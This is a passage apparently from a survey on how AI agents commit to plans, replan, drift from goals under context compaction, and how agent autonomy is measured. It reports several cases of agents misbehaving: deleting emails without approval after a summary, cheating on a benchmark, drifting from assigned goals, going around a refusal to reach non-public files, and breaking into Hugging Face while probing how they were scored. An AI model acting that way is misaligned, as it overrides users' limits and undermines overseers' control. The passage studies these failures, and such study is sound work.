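| 50 | 2.26 |
| 60 | 0.71 |

In slow worlds, few new options appear and the agent usually has time to consider them, so filtering saves little. As the world speeds up, the least committed agent faces more interruptions and has less time to deal with each. When the world changes faster still, the agent completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so each opportunity it filters out matters more. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything, so there was almost no difference between them.

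Pollack also found that, beyond a certain point, more commitment didn't improve performance and less didn't worsen it.

These results are consistent with the cautious agent's success in fast-changing worlds where planning takes no time. Pollack's less committed agents lost time reconsidering, and her committed agents could still respond to an important enough option. A bold agent with no such override keeps walking towards a hole that has disappeared.

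### Letting the agent choose its own policy

In all these experiments, the designer fixed the agent's commitment in advance. Schut and Wooldridge instead let the agent decide during the run whether to reconsider. Their agent follows this loop:

1. Observe the world and update beliefs.
2. Decide whether to reconsider. If not, go to step 5.
3. List the available options and choose which intentions to pursue.
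4. If the current plan no longer suits those intentions, make a new one.
5. Carry out the next action in the plan and return to step 1.

The decision in step 2 uses a method by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as a possible action. The agent estimates how much better its next action would be if it deliberated first, subtracts what it would lose through the delay, and deliberates only if the result is positive.

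Computing these values exactly usually takes too much computation, so the Tileworld agent uses a rough substitute. It keeps heading for its current hole if d < D/n, where d is the distance to that hole, D is the average distance to a square on the grid, and n is the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. Otherwise, it deliberates again. For example, if D is 8 and n is 2, the agent keeps going when its hole is 3 squares away but deliberates when the hole is 6 squares away.

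When planning took no time, this adaptive agent outperformed both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of environmental change. As planning time increased, the adaptive agent became about as effective as the bold agent while making far fewer moves. It also became less committed to its plans the faster its environment changed, as expected.

Less intuitively, the agent reconsidered more often when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent makes a long plan, so it has to replan sooner. A simpler explanation is that the substitute rule doesn't penalize the agent for time spent planning. A longer planning period increases n, which makes the agent more likely to deliberate, and nothing in the rule offsets this.

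The agent also relied on its designers for the rate at which holes appeared, which stayed constant. Schut and Wooldridge consider the agent more autonomous because it chooses its own level of commitment. That is reasonable for this one decision, but the designers still supplied the rule and the estimates the agent uses to make it.

An agent wouldn't have to decide whether to keep its plan if it had already worked out the best action for every possible situation. It can't prepare for everything, which is partly why commitment is useful. Simari and Parsons calculated how large a policy covering every situation would be for an agent on a grid with holes. An n × n grid has n² positions for the agent and 2 to the power n² arrangements of holes, so a 4 × 4 grid has 1,048,576 states and a 20 × 20 grid has about 10¹²³. They could solve only very small grids exactly, so they used approximations for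 larger ones. On a 7 × 7 grid, the approximations beat Schut and Wooldridge's agent, which commits to one plan at a time, even when planning took that agent no time. On a 20 × 20 grid, Schut and Wooldridge's agent did much better in worlds that changed slowly and never did worse.

### A small model of how often to check

An agent can use the earlier calculation for checking a supplier's prices to decide how often to check its plan. As an illustration, suppose that checking a plan costs c, the plan fails with a small probability h at each step, and each step on a failed plan wastes w. Checking every k steps then costs the agent, per step, about

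c/k + hwk/2,

which is lowest when k = √(2c/(hw)).

With c = 4, w = 1 and h = 0.02, the best interval is √(8/0.02) = 20 steps. If the plan is four times as likely to fail, so that h = 0.08, the interval halves to 10 steps.

| Steps between checks | Cost per step, h = 0.02 | Cost per step, h = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.01 | 4.04 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 1.70 |

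When h = 0.02, checking at every step has ten times the overhead of the best policy. Checking twice or half as often as the best policy adds only 25%, so a rough estimate of h is good enough.

The model assumes that failures are rare, that h stays constant, that every check detects any failure that has occurred, and that the environment doesn't change while the agent checks. The first assumption doesn't hold for the entry of 1.70, which is too high because an agent here can't waste more than one unit per step. An exact calculation that counts the step on which the plan fails as wasted gives best intervals of 23 and 15 steps, instead of 20 and 10.

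A changing failure rate is a bigger problem. If a supplier's website goes down, several parts of the shop agent's plan may fail together, so the agent should check the plan immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled time. Checking at fixed intervals works best as a backup, to catch failures that produce no surprising observation.

The model also leaves out the plan's length. With ten steps left and h = 0.02, an agent that never checks wastes about one unit on average, which is less than a single check uses. The model leaves out new opportunities too, so it can't reproduce Pollack's finding that the advantage of commitment at first grows with the rate of change. That advantage came from the growing number of options that interrupted the less committed agent.

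### Repairing, replanning and changing the goal

An agent that finds a fault in its plan can *repair* the plan by keeping the parts that still work and replacing the rest. It can also make a new plan from its current situation, or change the goal. In Schut and Wooldridge's loop, the agent can change its intentions in step 3 and make a new plan in step 4, but there is no separate operation for repair.

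Suppose the shop agent has ordered 21 units and the supplier cancels. Repairing the plan means placing the same order with another supplier. Making a new plan means deciding again how many units to order, when and from whom. Changing the goal might mean no longer stocking the product.

Repairing a plan is cheaper than replacing it when r + e < f, where r is the cost of the repair, f is the cost of making a new plan, and e is how much more the repaired plan costs to carry out than the new one. Suppose a repair costs $0.50, a new plan costs $3, and the repaired plan uses a replacement supplier that charges $0.50 more per unit than the best alternative. For 21 units, r + e is $11, so the agent should make a new plan. For two units, it is $1.50, so the agent should repair the old one. The agent can't know e for certain until it has made the new plan, so it has to estimate it.

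A new plan may also conflict with promises the agent made under the old one, such as a delivery date it gave a customer. Changing the goal makes sense if the goal isn't worth the resources that even the best available plan would need, or if something more important has come up, like the driving agent's need to regain control on ice. If a user set the goal, the agent should usually ask them before dropping it.

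In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ways for an agent to continue after a user changes the goal. Agents in their benchmark use websites for tasks such as finding a flight, and receive new instructions as they work. They tested six strategies with one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on a subset of the tasks. *Rewriting* combines all the instructions so far into a single statement of the goal. *Clearing* removes the record of earlier steps from the model's input. *Restarting* clears that record and resets the browser. The score is the average share of requirements the agent met.

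| Strategy | Score | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.647 | 50.3 | 807,000 |
| Continue and rewrite | 0.718 | 44.9 | 659,000 |
| Clear | 0.648 | 53.6 | 667,000 |
| Clear and rewrite | 0.663 | 52.8 | 673,000 |
| Restart | 0.586 | 59.7 | 692,000 |
| Restart and rewrite | 0.525 | 61.5 | 844,000 |

Continuing with a rewritten goal is closest to repair, because the agent keeps its history and its progress in the browser. This approach scored best and used the fewest steps and tokens. Clearing the history and rewriting the goal resembles making a new plan from the current situation, and it did slightly better than continuing unchanged. Restarting did worst because the agent lost the pages it had found and the filters it had set.

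The comparison put restarting at a disadvantage it wouldn't always have, because every strategy had the same limit of 100 steps and a restarted agent had to begin the task again with fewer left. Restarting could also work better when the old browser state contains a mistake the agent can't find. For ordinary changes of requirements, however, these results favour stating the new goal clearly and reusing as much existing work as possible.

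### How often language-model agents should plan

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, tested how often a language-model agent should write a new plan. They argue that planning is worthwhile when the expected gain in future reward outweighs the tokens and time it uses and the instability it causes, where frequent new plans make an agent change course and undo its own progress. They model instability as k × f × (1 − Q), where k is a constant, f is how often the agent plans and Q is the average quality of its plans. Perfect plans would cause no instability under this formula, so a better planner could plan more often without adding instability.

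In the first experiment, Llama-3.3-70B played two games without any extra training. In one, it had to find a route through a network it could only partly see. The other was Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game in which the agent has to gather resources, make tools and survive. Different versions of the agent planned at every step, at fixed intervals or never, with 100 runs of each version.

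Planning at intermediate intervals worked best in both games. In the network game, the agent that planned at every step went back to the place it had just left more often than any other agent, though the agent that never planned also backtracked a lot. Paglieri and colleagues found a similar pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a third game. But the 70B model couldn't reliably choose when to plan. Told to plan only when necessary, it tended to plan always or never.

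They therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make this choice. They first trained it on 1,024 Crafter games in which the larger model had planned at intervals of 2 to 12 steps. They then used reinforcement learning in the game, which rewarded progress and could penalise the model for each token in its plans. At every step, the model could either write a new plan before acting or continue with the old one.

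| Training before reinforcement learning | Result of letting the agent choose when to plan |
|---|---|
| None | Worse than an agent that never planned |
| Example games | Better than an agent that had learned from the same games without plans and never planned |

An agent can therefore learn when to plan, but in this experiment it needed examples first. After training on the examples alone, it completed 16% of its plans and appropriately dropped 35%. Reinforcement learning then raised these figures to 20% and 41%. The low completion rate isn't necessarily a failure, because an agent should abandon a plan when changes in the game make it useless.

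The small trained agent also scored slightly higher than the untrained 70B model, 0.387 to 0.379, while generating 85% fewer tokens. Only the small model had trained on Crafter, so this result doesn't show how much planning helped. The comparison with the agent that never planned is better evidence. Increasing the penalty for planning made the agent plan less without greatly reducing its performance, which suggests it had learned to do some of the work without writing it down.

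Both main games wait for the agent to move, so it lost nothing by delaying, as in Tileworld when planning takes no time. The same is true of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, where reviewing the plan every morning for months would use only tokens and context space. The final balance would show whether the business did well, but an observer would need the trace to tell an agent that kept a bad supplier too long from one that kept abandoning good suppliers.

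### Tests in which requirements change

In Zhang and colleagues' full benchmark, five models attempted 181 web tasks. Some new instructions added a requirement, such as "nonstop flights only", and others replaced one. A third group depended on what the agent found. For example, a user who wanted a daytime flight might accept an overnight one if daytime flights cost over $150 more. Each instruction arrived when the agent had completed a particular stage, such as seeing the search results, because agents take different numbers of steps to reach the same stage.

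| Model | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 73.5% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.8% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.8% | 28.2% |

DeepSeek's model also judged the results, so its narrow lead in completed tasks deserves some caution.

The changes explain only part of the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues took 30 tasks in which the user only added requirements, and compared adding them gradually with giving them all at the start. Across the five models, adding them gradually improved 32% of the results, worsened 28% and left 40% unchanged. Claude's average score fell on both sets of tasks, while GPT's and Qwen's rose. Gradual instructions can break a hard task into manageable stages, but they can also force the agent to redo work.

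An agent's first reaction also poorly predicted whether it would meet a new requirement. The judge considered the agents' immediate response appropriate about two thirds of the time. Gemini met an average of 72.0% of requirements after an appropriate response and 69.6% after an inappropriate one. In one case, an agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable but then chose a more expensive one. Changing a plan and carrying out the change are separate abilities, and an observer who watches only the next few actions could misjudge both.

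Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AdaPlanBench*, studied how agents repeatedly revise plans, without having them carry the plans out. They gave ten models 307 household tasks with hidden constraints and revealed a constraint only when a plan broke it. An agent asked to remove wrinkles from a suit might suggest an iron, then learn that there is no iron at home and that the user worries about tools that produce high heat. At the difficulty level used for the main results, tasks averaged about 41 hidden constraints, of which a plan might break only a few.

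The models sometimes repeated mistakes they had already been told about. On average, 17.9% of tasks ended early because a model had gone two turns without breaking a new constraint or producing a valid plan, which usually meant it was breaking old ones.

Many plans that satisfied every constraint were still bad. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 91.2% of tasks with a plan that broke no constraints, but only 34.5% of its plans also passed a check on whether they were feasible, physically plausible, effective and safe. For GPT-5, the best model in the test, the figures were 89.6% and 67.8%. Newer models may do better, but the gap shows a risk of repairing a plan one objection at a time. An agent planning how to get wrinkles out of a suit can remove the iron, the heat and everything else the user objects to, and end up with a plan that doesn't get the wrinkles out.

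## Why do long runs depart from the goal they were given?

Over a long run, an agent's behaviour can gradually depart from its original goal, which researchers call *goal drift*. This differs from deliberate revision because neither the user nor the agent has decided to change the goal.

A long run can depart from its goal for several reasons. An instruction can disappear when the harness summarises a long history. A model can repeat the kinds of mistake already in its record, or keep pursuing a sub-goal that no longer serves the main goal. An agent can also declare the work finished too early, or keep retrying an action that has failed. These failures can look alike in the final result but need different remedies. For example, restating the user's instructions helps an agent that has lost them but does little for one that is copying its own mistakes.

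### Instructions lost in a summary

When a history gets too long for the context window, most harnesses shorten it, as Codex does, through a process called *compaction*.

1. The harness compares the length of the history with a threshold, often 90% to 95% of the context window.
2. At the threshold, it asks a model to summarise the work so far.
3. It replaces the history in the model's input with the summary.
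4. The agent continues, and the next summary covers the old summary and everything that has happened since.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that anything the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model. The agent can reread files it has written, but an instruction the user typed into the conversation may not be saved anywhere else. According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), the agent also can't tell from the summary alone that something is missing.

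Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Lost in Context Compaction*, 2026) tested this with an email agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The user asked for suggestions of emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to." Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised it, and the agent then received a scripted message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before the summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions.

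The summary kept the constraint in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). It did so in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user restated the constraint straight after the summary, the total fell from 30 sessions to 13. One reason some violations remained may be that a summary can change the task as well as drop a constraint. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam.

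In a wider test, Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long conversations and records of tool use. The summarising methods kept only 17% of the constraints on average. Labelling a constraint as important raised retention, but with one model and prompt the rise was only from 9.1% to 22.0%.

These were mostly small or older models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied frontier models from early 2026 on much longer tasks. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The prompt states three rules once, at the start: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't submit work derived from the original. The table shows how many of these rules were missing from successive summaries, averaged across models.

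| Summary | Average number of rules missing, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

The harness's instructions explicitly required constraints to stay in the summary. Once a rule disappeared, nothing restored it, so the losses accumulated. If every rule had the same chance of disappearing from each summary, losing 0.92 rules in the first would imply losing about 2.9 by the tenth. The actual loss was smaller, probably in part because the models differed so much. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

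The missing rules had little visible effect on scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether the harness summarised their work early or late, because they could recover their progress from files. A benchmark that scores only the finished program may not detect a lost rule about how to build it.

The losses also don't explain when agents began to cheat, because in these runs cheating started before the first summary, while the rules were still in the model's input. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule may instead make a model less likely to restate it. The email experiment gives better evidence that a lost instruction can cause a violation, because restating the constraint reduced the number of deletions.

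Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6.2% of users' requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of their instructions about how to work and 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. Overall, the summaries kept 81% of constraints, far more than the 17% in Wang and colleagues' test.

The difference probably comes from both the models and the material. Wang and colleagues placed most of their constraints in unrelated histories, where little would lead a summariser to connect them with the task. But even when the constraints came from real coding issues, none of their methods kept more than 28.6% of them. Both studies found that instructions about how to work were especially easy to lose.

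### Storing goals and progress outside the context window

An agent can protect its progress by writing it to files. When the harness summarised GPT-5.3-Codex's context more often, the model's score fell on PaperBench, in which agents reproduce research papers, but stayed roughly level on ProgramBench, where files held almost everything the model needed to continue.

Writing down its progress may also help an agent keep count. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models kept an explicit, written counter without error. In an earlier study of 196 dependent tool calls, models lost count when they had to track the round number implicitly. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of writing the number down.

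Storing an agent's full history doesn't necessarily help it. Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file and told the agent where to find it. On PaperBench, this made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent has no reason to search the file unless it suspects that it has forgotten something, and it can't tell from a summary that a rule has been left out.

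Wang and colleagues had more success with a short list that the agent didn't have to look for. A small model read each user message and copied any constraint into the list, which the harness attached to the summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of constraints. The researchers then asked questions with two possible answers, only one of which respected the constraint. With ordinary summaries, models chose the answer that respected it about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the list attached, they chose it 93% to 96% of the time.

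The list covers only what users write, so it would miss a rule in a company handbook that the agent opened during the run. It also has to drop constraints that the user later withdraws.

A harness could restate the list in every call. If calls averaged 100,000 tokens, a 200-token list would add only 0.2% to the input, as long as the harness removed the previous copy each time. The email experiment restated a constraint only once, so it doesn't show whether restating it in every call would have prevented the remaining deletions.

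The agent also shouldn't be free to rewrite everything in its files. The shop agent has to update its record of orders, but it could weaken the owner's goal by editing it. Standing goals that the agent can't delete, like those in Trumpler and colleagues' experiments, avoid this problem.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that the chance of a mistake can rise as a run continues, whereas calculations that treat errors as independent assume it stays the same.

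The researchers used a task that required no planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, it received a word and had to look up the number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

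The length of the history alone could have caused this. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting a step as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Language models learn to produce likely continuations of text, so a history full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely. Larger models handled long, error-free histories better, but mistakes in the history still lowered their accuracy. The effect also appeared in agent benchmarks, including ALFWorld and WebShop.

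Self-conditioning makes a run worse after the first mistake. It doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, because until that mistake there are none to copy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps until its first one and on 5% afterwards. It still has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps perfectly, but it makes about 2.5 mistakes on average, compared with one if the rate had stayed at 1%.

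Models trained to reason before answering did much better. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Reasoning also helped models complete longer sequences of additions in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six.

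Later work shows that reasoning doesn't always remove the effect. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem and an incorrect attempt at solving it, and told them to check the attempt before writing a new solution. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, chosen because models solved them sometimes but not always.

| Model | No earlier attempt | One incorrect attempt |
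|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The failed attempt influenced how the models reasoned. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the incorrect one than solutions written from scratch were. Telling the models that the attempt was wrong didn't remove the effect.

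Qwen3 was robust in Sinha and colleagues' experiment but not in this one, probably because the histories differed. In the addition task, the history contained only the model's past answers, and the model could work out each new step independently. Here the history contained a complete, plausible argument about the problem the model had to solve.

The strongest models in the table lost only a few points, and almost nothing on some other problem sets. These models date from 2025, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for the strongest models of 2026 than for smaller models. But neither study tested the 2026 models.

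Agents also recover from many of their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. On average, they recovered from 71.9% of the errors in a successful run and 37.8% in an unsuccessful one. This doesn't prove that recovery caused the success, since easier tasks may produce errors that are easier to fix. But it does show that a mistake in the history can also help an agent, especially if the history includes a correction.

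Starting a fresh session is the most direct remedy. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the earlier history reduced self-conditioning in models that didn't reason before answering. Telling models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a similar approach for larger tasks, in which each sub-goal has its own context so that a mistake in one doesn't spread to unrelated work.

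Starting a new session also removes useful information, which is why ReAcTree did better with shared memory. The new session therefore needs the goal, the rules and a reliable account of the current state, but not every failed attempt.

### Sub-goals that outlast their purpose

An agent may also keep pursuing a sub-goal that no longer serves the original goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this *intrinsification*. They tested for it in a simulated investment fund, where an agent bought and sold stocks each quarter. The agent's goal was either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and the available stocks forced it to choose between the two.

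The agent faced two kinds of pressure, sometimes together. The first consisted of messages supporting the other goal, such as emails from unhappy stakeholders or news of rival funds doing better, along with distracting technical questions. If the agent began to drift, it also received articles praising its new strategy. None of these messages directly told it to change its goal.

The second kind of pressure was a temporary sub-goal. The agent had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then return to reducing emissions. It had to detect on its own when the fund had reached that size.

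Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline in which the agent faced no pressure. They scored drift in two ways:

- **Through action:** the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in the baseline, minus the same share in the test. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2.
- **Through inaction:** the share of the final portfolio that the agent left in stocks it should have sold, minus the same share in the baseline.

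A score of 0 means no drift, and the maximum is 1.

When the prompt only told the agent to maximise profits, drift through action under pressure from messages ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both above 0.9. Adding that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the scores.

Some of the behaviour under the weaker prompt may have reflected a reasonable interpretation of the job. A fund manager would normally take stakeholders' objections seriously, and the prompt included no instruction to ignore them. The results under the stronger prompt are clearer evidence of drift because that prompt rules out this interpretation.

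Returning from the temporary sub-goal was harder, even with the stronger prompt. The models usually drifted more through inaction than through action. For example, an agent could resume buying the right stocks but fail to sell the wrong ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters on the sub-goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still invested new money correctly after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and showed only slight drift through inaction in the hardest tests.

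These agents seem to have continued whatever pattern of behaviour was in their record, which fits the evidence better than the idea that they had come to value profit for itself. When Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's record of pursuing the sub-goal with meaningless text of the same length, drift mostly fell. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call it only suggestive.

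In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and a clearer prompt. They also had some of these models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. This resembles one agent handing a task to another, or a developer switching to a better model halfway through.

| Model | Under pressure from the start | After taking over the drifting run |
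|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Almost no drift | Consistently returned to the goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Almost no drift | Usually recognised the goal but struggled to pursue it |
| Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Almost no drift | Drifted further |

The newer models largely resisted the original pressure, but many still followed a bad example in their history. When they took over after 32 quarters of a temporary sub-goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, much like the models in the earlier study.

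Recovery after a handover also depended on the setting. Menon and colleagues had agents order a hospital queue by insurance status while messages urged them to put the sickest patients first. Most models recovered much better in this task than when managing a portfolio, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler. The models' values may also have affected the results. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that the direction of a conflict affected how likely coding agents were to break a constraint. It identifies the agent's values, pressure from the environment and accumulated context as possible causes.

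All the newer models in Menon and colleagues' study date from 2025. The results make it unlikely that the strongest models of 2026 would drift under the original messages alone, but they do not show how those models would handle a long, misleading history. Results from different studies are also hard to combine because researchers have no standard measure of goal drift, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out.

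### Two incidents from 2026

Two incidents in 2026 involved sub-goals that agents had derived themselves, unlike the ones researchers assigned in these experiments.

In one case, an OpenAI agent was asked to gather public data on medical spending. After being denied access by one route, it reached non-public files on an Australian government portal. Its sub-goal was probably to get the data, which is natural for this task, but in pursuing it the agent went beyond the request, which covered only public data. An agent can work around a refusal when it should treat it as a limit on the task.

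The agent may have been trying to complete the assignment throughout, so the incident doesn't show that access was a goal in itself. The outcome also doesn't show whether the agent understood that the files were non-public, or whether a summary had dropped an instruction that would have stopped it.

In the other incident, in July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, judged in its August report that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their evaluation was scored. Learning about the scoring could be a sub-goal of doing well in the evaluation. This suggests that a sub-goal about how success is measured can replace the work being measured.

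METR's judgement is an inference about motives, so it can't establish that the agents valued this knowledge for its own sake. To test that, researchers would have to make the knowledge useless for the score and see whether the agents still pursued it. Arike and colleagues' temporary sub-goal provides this kind of test, although the researchers had supplied it themselves. Neither incident shows how often agents behave this way, because neither comes with a count of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong.

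### Stopping early and repeating failed actions

Many harnesses end the run when the model sends a message without a tool call, so a model that treats partial progress as success can stop too early.

Salle and colleagues write that agents on PaperBench "tend to stop early". Whenever a model replied without a tool call, they had the harness prompt it to take the next step, with a message that it had plenty of time left. They mention early stopping as a reason for this design but don't measure how often it happened, so it is weak evidence about how common the problem is in models of 2026. More time also helps only up to a point, since scores in the original PaperBench experiments mostly levelled off within the first few hours of a 36-hour run.

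An agent can also fail to stop when it should. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, because having the failed call in their input makes the same call more likely.

Repeated attempts therefore help less than they appear to. In a hypothetical example, an agent with a 40% chance of success on each of three independent attempts succeeds at least once 78% of the time. If its chance drops to 20% after a failure, that falls to 62%. *Feedback That Backfires* concludes that extra attempts help only if the harness makes them different. A harness could do this by blocking exact repeats or starting the next attempt without the failed one in the input. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it kept revising its own solutions but improved steadily when it took a majority vote among independent ones.

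The usual remedy for premature completion is a separate checker, such as a test suite or another model that examines the result. According to *The Horizon Gap*, models that try to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably improve it and can make it worse. The survey also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors but have more trouble finding the ones that remain. If that is right, better models will still need independent checks.

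Even an imperfect checker can help. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time when it claims to have finished. If a checker accepted 95% of finished work and 20% of unfinished work, 92% of the work it accepted would be finished. The gain would be smaller if the checker used the same model as the agent and made the same mistakes.

The checker also needs the user's original instructions to know what to look for. A test suite can confirm that a rebuilt program works, but not that the agent built it without copying the original. The agent's latest summary may leave out the rule against copying, so a checker that relies on that summary may not test for it.

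## How can autonomy be measured from the tasks an agent carries out?

An agent's autonomy is the degree to which it operates without a person or another system. Its owner has reason to measure this, because an agent that drifts from its goal or misreads a change can do more damage when nobody is involved in its work. Some researchers judge autonomy from how developers built the agent, and others measure it from what the agent does during a run.

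### Autonomy, capability and authority

Capability is how well an agent can do the work, and authority is what it is allowed to decide. Suppose the shop agent is good enough to negotiate a supply contract, and the owner lets it order up to 50 units without asking. If it still asks before every order, it has high capability, moderate authority and low autonomy.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. For example, developers may require a capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let an agent that can only call a calculator run unsupervised.

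Companies make a similar choice when they grant authority. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil rates each system from C1 to C5 for what it can do and from A1 to A5 for what the company allows it to do. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and complete the whole job (C4), but a person supervises it and approves consequential actions (A3), because an unsupervised repair can corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out tasks (C3) but may only give advice (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

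In this scheme, a system's capability rating caps the authority it can receive. The same cap shouldn't apply to autonomy, because a simple system can work alone if its task is simple enough, as with Feng and colleagues' calculator agent.

Trumpler and colleagues define autonomy by how independently an agent makes decisions in practice, so measuring it requires observing the agent while it runs, not just examining its design beforehand.

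### Levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues divide autonomy into five levels according to the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the agent works | Example from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on demand while the user plans and decides | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the user, who can take over at any time | OpenAI's Operator |
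| 3 | Consultant | Does most of the planning and work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is blocked or needs approval | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision while the user can only watch or switch it off | Voyager, the Minecraft agent |

An agent can work at different levels of autonomy with the same model, tools and request. In one example, a user wants a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 3, the agent asks which areas of the literature to explore further. At level 4, it chooses a format for the report and asks the user to confirm it. At level 5, it delivers a finished report without asking anything.

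Researchers can apply these levels without running an agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents, including only those at level 2 or above. They relied on public information and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. This method makes it practical to cover many products, but the results depend on what developers disclose. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the index's 1,350 entries.

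Trumpler and colleagues object that such levels rely on judgement, allow only a few distinct values and can't track an agent over time. For example, a level 3 agent that starts asking half as many questions may still be rated level 3.

### Scoring the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assess an agent's autonomy by reading its orchestration code, the part of the harness that routes inputs and outputs between models, tools and users. They studied AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and ten applications that use it. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes.

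The table shows the two ends of each scale and the number of applications at the higher end. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures how closely the researchers agreed before they settled on a joint score. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications scored higher | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
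| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing | Open access to the internet and the local machine | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed interactions between agents | No limit on interactions | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

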